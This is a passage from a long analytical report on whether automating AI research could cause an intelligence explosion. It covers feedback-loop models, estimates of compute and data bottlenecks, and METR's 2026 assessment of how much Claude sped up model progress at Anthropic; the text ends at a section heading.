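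Davidson and Houlden test the reply by requiring training time in their model to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. With a typical accelerating *r*, this uses up one in every six software doublings and moves their forecasts by only one or two percentage points. But they assume that training can keep getting shorter for as long as necessary, which is the part of the reply most open to doubt.

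### The forecast

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from their ranges. They measured the results in years of AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024, when they assume that software and compute each contributed half:

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years' worth | 18% | 12% |

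Forethought's researchers round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 per cent and warn against trusting more than the first digit. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress might mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. Fitting thirty years of progress into one would take either implausibly large efficiency gains or a completely new approach to AI.

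Much of the one-year forecast comes from the initial jump in the speed of software progress. Software provides only half of normal progress, so fitting three years' worth into one year requires software to advance six times as fast as usual. Under Forethought's assumptions, the initial jump has about a 60 per cent chance of being at least that large. If it is, no further acceleration is needed, as long as progress doesn't slow down much during the year. The four-month forecasts depend far more on acceleration. Three years of progress in four months requires software to advance 18 times as fast as usual, and the initial jump is that large only about a fifth of the time. Ten years in four months requires a factor of 60, which is above Forethought's range for the jump.

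Holding compute fixed makes the model conservative, since a company in this position would almost certainly buy more chips. But the model also leaves out any pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or deal with legal risks, which would slow progress. Davidson and Houlden describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

By late 2026, human researchers were still part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues test whether it could nevertheless sustain its own acceleration, by rearranging their condition into three terms that multiply together:

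return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research here is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The response of research to capability is how much more research gets done when the models improve, and the response of capability to efficiency is how much the models improve when the algorithms do. The product of the three measures how much further efficiency rises as a result of an initial gain. If a 1 per cent gain leads to enough extra research to raise efficiency by more than another 1 per cent, progress accelerates.

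In this version, Forethought's *r* already includes gains in capability, and with full automation, research effort rises in step with software. So *r* is comparable to the whole product as it would be once no human researchers were needed, rather than to the return to research alone.

For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because algorithmic efficiency was roughly tripling each year around 2024 and so were the staff and experimental compute of the leading laboratories. The response of capability to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and the calculation assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. Hardly any data exist on the remaining term, so they solve for it:

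1 × (response of research to capability) × 6.5 > 1

The missing number has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which gives the threshold of 15 per cent more research productivity per index point. On these figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point adds around 15 per cent to research effort, the effort roughly doubles, which is just enough to double efficiency again.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey of Anthropic's engineers in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The engineers reported a fourfold uplift, meaning they got about four times as much work done with AI as without it. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Assuming that uplift was close to nothing at the start, a fourfold uplift over 16 points works out to about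 9 per cent per point, compounded. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, and a doubling of efficiency increases research effort by only about half. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be more than ninefold.

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their own uplift. Faster engineers also do not speed up research by the same factor, because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

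But an average over those 16 points is a poor guide to the value of the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising because better models help with more of the work. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when neither model was much use to a researcher. They also point to OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company would be unlikely to do this unless the models had become much more useful. However, the same report raises the possibility that research effort is now growing much faster than before. If so, the return to research will be lower than 1 unless efficiency gains have sped up as well.

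The calibration is at least as sensitive to the return to research as to the uplift. Published estimates that count every part of a model's development find that algorithms improve between about threefold and tenfold a year. At tenfold, with the assumed growth in research effort unchanged, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent. The loop would then already be self-sustaining, which is hard to reconcile with the fairly steady progress of recent years. But the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends on a number that AI companies know far better than outside economists do.

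### Two conditions instead of one

Using a single *r* implies that enough mediocre AI researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper splits *r* into two returns that both have to exceed 1.

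The efficiency return concerns how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, and the capability return concerns the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress on one cannot make up for a lack of progress on the other. If only efficiency improves, the company gets huge amounts of work done on some tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less computing power for each.

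Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by comparing two growth rates. The efficiency of AI on a fixed set of tasks has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability return relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. From 2023 the longest time horizon doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. Without the part of the trend that came from more compute, the capability return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate assumes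 that METR's 96 tasks resemble AI research, and that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones.

Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain to support such an estimate. A firmer finding is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. On the central figures, that return is so close to the threshold of 1 that slowing efficiency gains by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion.

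Yet efficiency is also the input that researchers have measured least well. The estimates of its yearly improvement that Tadepalli combines range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than learning all the other inputs together.

The result applies to a different stage from Forethought's. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, though it can become tiny, while Eth and Davidson start when that share has reached zero. Tadepalli's model also counts AI's ability to choose research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency, and it leaves out the compute that experiments need.

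### Delays, and laboratories that learn from each other

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop in much the same way as epidemiologists describe an infection. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other, and AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The paper defines a reproduction number:

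(gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

Another condition is the share of each gain that reaches the next AI model. AI may produce many ideas that fail in testing or are never used in the next model. Suppose that better AI would raise research productivity by 2 units while harder problems lower it by 1.2. If every gain survived, the ratio of the two would be about 1.7. If only half of each gain reached the next model, the ratio would be about 0.8, and each improvement would have a weaker effect than the last.

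The overall speed of research doesn't appear in the formula. A company that hires more people or buys more chips will make faster progress, but in the basic model its reproduction number stays the same. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI is amplifying its own improvement. A loop may also have passed the threshold while its effect is still too small to see.

Delay limits how fast a loop above the threshold can grow. An improvement can multiply only about once per development cycle, no matter how fast the research is. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, its effect can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 in a year. A three-month cycle raises this limit to about 5.

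Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none does so alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's published ideas, shared software or former employees, the number for the pair is 1.1. This expresses mathematically Hanson's argument that progress comes from many innovators. It also means that measurements inside a single company might not reveal an explosion in the industry as a whole. The paper's simulations are demonstrations and do not estimate the real reproduction number.

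### Why acceleration need not run to infinity

In Forethought's basic equation, software becomes infinitely good within a finite time if *r* stays above 1. Nobody expects this to literally happen, and Davidson and Houlden avoid it by setting a ceiling on how good software can get. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) that the equation can go wrong long before software reaches any ceiling, because it treats improvement as continuous when real improvement comes in rounds that each take time.

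Software can double faster either because each round brings a larger gain or because the rounds get shorter. Only shorter rounds could produce infinite growth. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first four multiply an AI's ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. After a year the AI is 32,768 times as capable. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the AI's ability is still finite and would remain so at every later date. For it to become infinite, the rounds would have to shrink quickly towards zero length, as in Chalmers's example of ever faster computers.

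Ord thinks this is very unlikely. Some rounds are very short, such as rewriting the program around a model, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of gains. The reply to the objection about training time has the same weakness, since training could get much shorter and still reach some minimum. With such a minimum, growth would speed up as AI took over the work, settle at a constant and very high rate when the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. A minimum round length would not change the threshold for acceleration, and it would probably matter most for the fastest of Forethought's simulations, such as those with ten years of progress in four months.

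If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, Forethought's equation would imply a curve heading for infinity, but Ord shows that the same figures also fit a curve that never gets there. He also warns against reading too much into time horizons, because an infinite time horizon would only mean that a model never failed at the kind of task in the test. He suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report how long each round takes, especially for the main stages of training.

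## The dispute over whether computing power would hold the process back

In Forethought's model, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays fixed, but the researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If all the chips are busy, a million researchers have to wait for results just as a thousand would. They could plan their experiments better, but only up to a point, and as ideas get harder to find, each new one takes more experiments. Sceptics therefore expect progress on fixed hardware to speed up for a while and then slow down.

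### What unlimited researchers could achieve

Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution to describe how two inputs combine:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* the compute available for experiments, *L* the amount of research labour, and *α* the weight on compute. The exponent *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is below zero, the inputs are complements, and adding labour alone can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. If *ρ* is zero or higher, there is no ceiling.

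Suppose the weights are equal, *ρ* is −0.5, and both inputs start at 1, so the pace is also 1. If labour alone rises a hundredfold, *L*^*ρ* falls to 0.1 and the bracket to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Raising that to the power 1/*ρ*, or −2, gives a pace of 3.3. As labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−2) = 4, so no number of AI researchers could make progress more than four times as fast.

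The ceiling is very sensitive to the exponent:

| *ρ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Tom Davidson discusses this version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that estimates of *ρ* from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI used a figure for American manufacturing equivalent to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6, and concluded that an explosion in software would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

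### Evidence from four AI companies

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) instead studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per employee. If researchers and compute are complements, the amount of compute per employee should change less.

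Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used in training. From these they estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by one per cent. It equals 1/(1 − *ρ*), so the inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

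The estimate is 2.58 when the input is compute, which would make an intelligence explosion possible with a fixed supply of chips. But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments about as large as a leading training run, which gives an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

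The two results conflict because the price of compute and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, which looks like substitution. But leading training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages. The companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

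Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The sources may define research differently, and the size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The first estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute in another way.

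If the second version is right, an explosion with a fixed supply of chips would require each discovery to make the next one easier to find. If discoveries did get easier, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

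He adds that long-run estimates of *ρ* are closer to zero because businesses need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks. They could look for ideas that work in small experiments, stop failing experiments early, or improve the programs around a model without retraining it. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of these routes.

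Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu point out that this does not help if experiments have to match the capability of the leading models, because the same algorithms also make those models more capable.

Davidson doubts that researchers need such large experiments. He argues that the number of them the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures that support the first claim. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continued for five years, the number of leading-size training runs that the stock could support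 would fall to about a fifth of its current level. But AI companies also hired many more researchers over the past decade, and their training runs kept growing, so the steady progress is weak evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed.

Davidson's estimate that *ρ* probably lies between −0.2 and 0 relies heavily on judgement. After talking to AI researchers, he finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress by less than tenfold, though he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling on the speed-up. He also says that the exact value within his range matters little until research labour has grown more than a thousandfold, but by that point the table already shows a pace of 10 for *ρ* = −0.2 and 32 for *ρ* = 0.

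Even without a ceiling, an explosion would not be guaranteed. When *ρ* is zero, the weight on compute still determines how much extra researchers can achieve. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put this weight at about two thirds for leading AI companies, based on the share of research spending that goes to compute. Doubling the number of researchers on fixed chips would then increase effective research effort by only 26 per cent, and the return to research, *r*, would fall by two thirds. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI, so this reduction would put all of them well below the threshold of 1. Forethought's correction for the same problem was much smaller, from 4 to 3.

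Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient within a year on fixed hardware.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute could run short for training as well as for experiments, because an algorithm may need a large training run before it shows much benefit. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out where this gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

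Researchers took a small language model, undid well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, even including the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to published estimates, improvements the researchers did not test contributed less than another factor of ten. That left most of the 22,000-fold reduction unexplained.

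Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes, using both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they can account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributes 3.7. Together these multiply to about 1,300, and everything else in the total contributes a factor of only 2.6.

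This affects how to interpret a measured rate of algorithmic progress. A company that invented nothing after the transformer would still seem to make progress every year if it kept training larger transformers and comparing them with LSTMs. In an example from the paper, efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but does not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer. If compute stopped growing, these gains would stop. New algorithms that work best at large scale would also be harder to discover, because they may show little advantage in small tests.

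The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the learned numbers in a neural network, so the result for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become important since then.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they knew they would soon have more compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

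*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a reply published in November, accepts that scale-dependent gains weaken the case for an explosion but argues that the effect is probably small. Suppose a company trains a model on 1 unit of compute one year and 3 units the next, and the old algorithms would have needed 10 units to match the new model. The apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. To measure the gain at fixed compute, the company can run the new algorithms on 1 unit and work out how much compute the old algorithms would need to match that result. If they would need 2.5 units, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

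Those numbers are invented, but they would cut the estimate of *r* by only about a quarter. Davidson's argument assumes that companies compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's, which leaves little time for growing compute to inflate the result. Forethought's 2025 model had already reduced *r* by nearly half for a similar reason. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) suggested that progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and said this could very plausibly block an explosion.

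Some newer evidence suggests that progress does not always require a much larger training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. He also says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The largest models may still have used more, since his claim covers only most of them. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with these claims if compute matters mainly for running experiments.

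Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss in OpenAI's published figures has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better algorithms, better data and more compute can all lower the loss, so the trend alone cannot settle the dispute.

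### Data as a second bottleneck

When AI models improve more than growth in compute can explain, forecasters usually count the difference as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of this difference comes from better training data. If so, AI researchers might be unable to continue the trend just by inventing better algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better model design with those from better training data. They compared GPT-2's design with a much more recent one, and a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended with a far larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. On what they call the naive reading of their result, better data accounted for most progress from 2019 to 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite contrary evidence that most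 older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although they expect that newer datasets may differ more.

Past gains from data may not continue. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that companies may be able to keep producing new reinforcement learning tasks, perhaps with AI doing much of the work.

Forethought replies that the need for data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. More efficient software needs less data as well as less compute, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Improving the quality of data would become harder once AI surpassed the human experts who now provide examples. But an AI could still produce better examples by thinking for a long time, and setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

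AI would also lose the benefit of learning from human writing about its field. Today's models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI invents something equally important, no such material will exist. The AI could write its own, but this would take time and compute.

Forethought argues that these handicaps would apply about equally at every stage. If every doubling of efficiency takes 50 per cent longer than expected, each can still be shorter than the one before. This holds as long as the handicap stays the same size. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling in Forethought's simple formula takes 11 per cent less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by about 12 per cent each time would cancel the acceleration. In the fuller model, doublings shorten by only about 3 per cent, so the handicap would need to grow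 by only about 3 per cent each time. Data might become steadily harder to produce, for example, if nobody could reliably check work far beyond human ability.

Forethought is less confident about the period before an explosion. It thinks a lack of data could plausibly delay the automation of AI research itself, because there are few detailed records of skills such as choosing a promising research direction. For the rest of the economy, it expects an explosion to produce AI that learns from as little data as a person does. Such an AI might need only a few months to gather enough data to learn most jobs, but it would not be available if the shortage of data prevented the explosion from starting.

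### More chips, and the money to buy them

If software progress stalled on a fixed stock of chips, AI could still help to make better chips and more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, treat these as separate feedback loops and give very rough estimates for each:

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
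|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 |

The chance of acceleration rises to 75 per cent with software and chip technology together, and to 90 per cent with all three loops. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

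The estimate for chip technology is based on past progress. Each time total research on computer hardware doubled, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about five times. That return is much higher than those estimated for software, although past hardware researchers also had growing budgets for equipment and physical experiments. The argument for chip production is that if robots could do all the work, from mining to running the factories, twice as many robots could build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots would raise output further.

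Davidson and colleagues describe a plausible "bumpy" scenario in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Progress later picks up again as AI improves chips and builds factories. In that case, superintelligence might arrive only after years of industrial expansion.

Money creates another loop, because more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This loop can operate inside a single company even if AI has little effect on the wider economy, and Cunningham and colleagues think it already does. They cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But most of the money these companies spend comes from investors rather than customers, so the loop depends on how much investors expect future models to earn.

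*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the feedback loops in research with the one through the economy. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough, but whether it would is much of the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that showed little sign of the economy-wide loop. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

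For now, compute is growing because companies are spending much more on it. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, spending must grow about 2.2-fold a year for compute to grow 3.3-fold. A company that spends $20 billion on compute this year would have to spend about $1 trillion five years from now. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for such increases, and that electricity could also run short. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, they have cancelled projects worth $85 billion.

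### An experiment to settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data cannot show how much compute limits research, and that experiments are the best way to make progress on the question. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves an AI system's software. Companies may normally give the largest budgets to their best researchers, so random assignment would help separate the effect of compute from that of talent. Ho and Whitfill would also test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests.

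Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, and replacing some of the people with AI agents to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

A small change in labour would reveal little about *ρ*. With ten times the labour and fixed compute, the formula predicts a pace of 2.3 if *ρ* is −0.5 and 3.2 if it is zero, and variation between research teams could easily hide that gap. With a thousand times the labour, the predictions are 3.8 and 32. No company could hire a thousand times as many people for a test, but it could run that many AI agents on a small research problem with limited compute for experiments.

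## The measured speed-up of research at Anthropic in 2026

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company released several figures about its own work during 2026. METR, a nonprofit, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that November. The published speed-ups range from less than 2 times to 12 times, mainly because some figures measure how much a person gets done and others measure how fast the models improve.

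### Code and staff estimates

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the essay Anthropic published in June. Before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024.

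Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But if the company had left the job undone for so long, it probably didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time.

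Coding is also only part of research. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates how much eight times as much code would raise a researcher's total output, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). In every model in the analysis, coding agents more than double output. As a rough illustration, suppose output is the product of coding and everything else, each raised to a power equal to its share of the job. If coding is a third of the job, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. If coding is half the job, the factor is about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the gain would be smaller if Claude writes longer code than a person would.

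Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic could do just as well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this point.

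People find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Someone who has just started using a better model tends to think more about the tasks it made much faster than about those it didn't speed up, which now fill most of the day. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey in a risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

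A better method is to assign models to people at random and measure the results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since both groups had AI, the pilot doesn't measure the uplift over working without it. It also used a single task with a clear score, the kind of task where AI tends to help most.

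### From "not yet" to "about two"

None of these figures measures how fast Anthropic's models improve, which is what the company's safety policy uses to define dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the policy's threshold when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the difference.

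Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

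METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic's share listing documents said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it had already done so.

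In September Anthropic also gave figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation implies that people still led most of the research in autumn 2026.

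### How METR measured the pace of progress

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

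The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index. To detect a change of pace, analysts fit a two-piece line to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one, according to the notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

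Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent slope is about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15. At the recent rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only errors in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Such assumptions matter more as benchmarks become saturated, meaning that models already get nearly everything right. Further progress then shows only on the few hardest questions, and the score depends heavily on how hard the analyst assumes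 those questions are. METR lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the reasons it could be wrong.

When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

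A single large jump can also look like a change of pace. Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous forum comment, shows that METR's data fit a jump at that model followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR's data on newer, unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, because these models continue the steeper trend. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that the underlying rate had not changed.

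Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade.

Progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on a wider range of tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, so a laboratory could double its progress on gradable tasks and still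 need people for work like this.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

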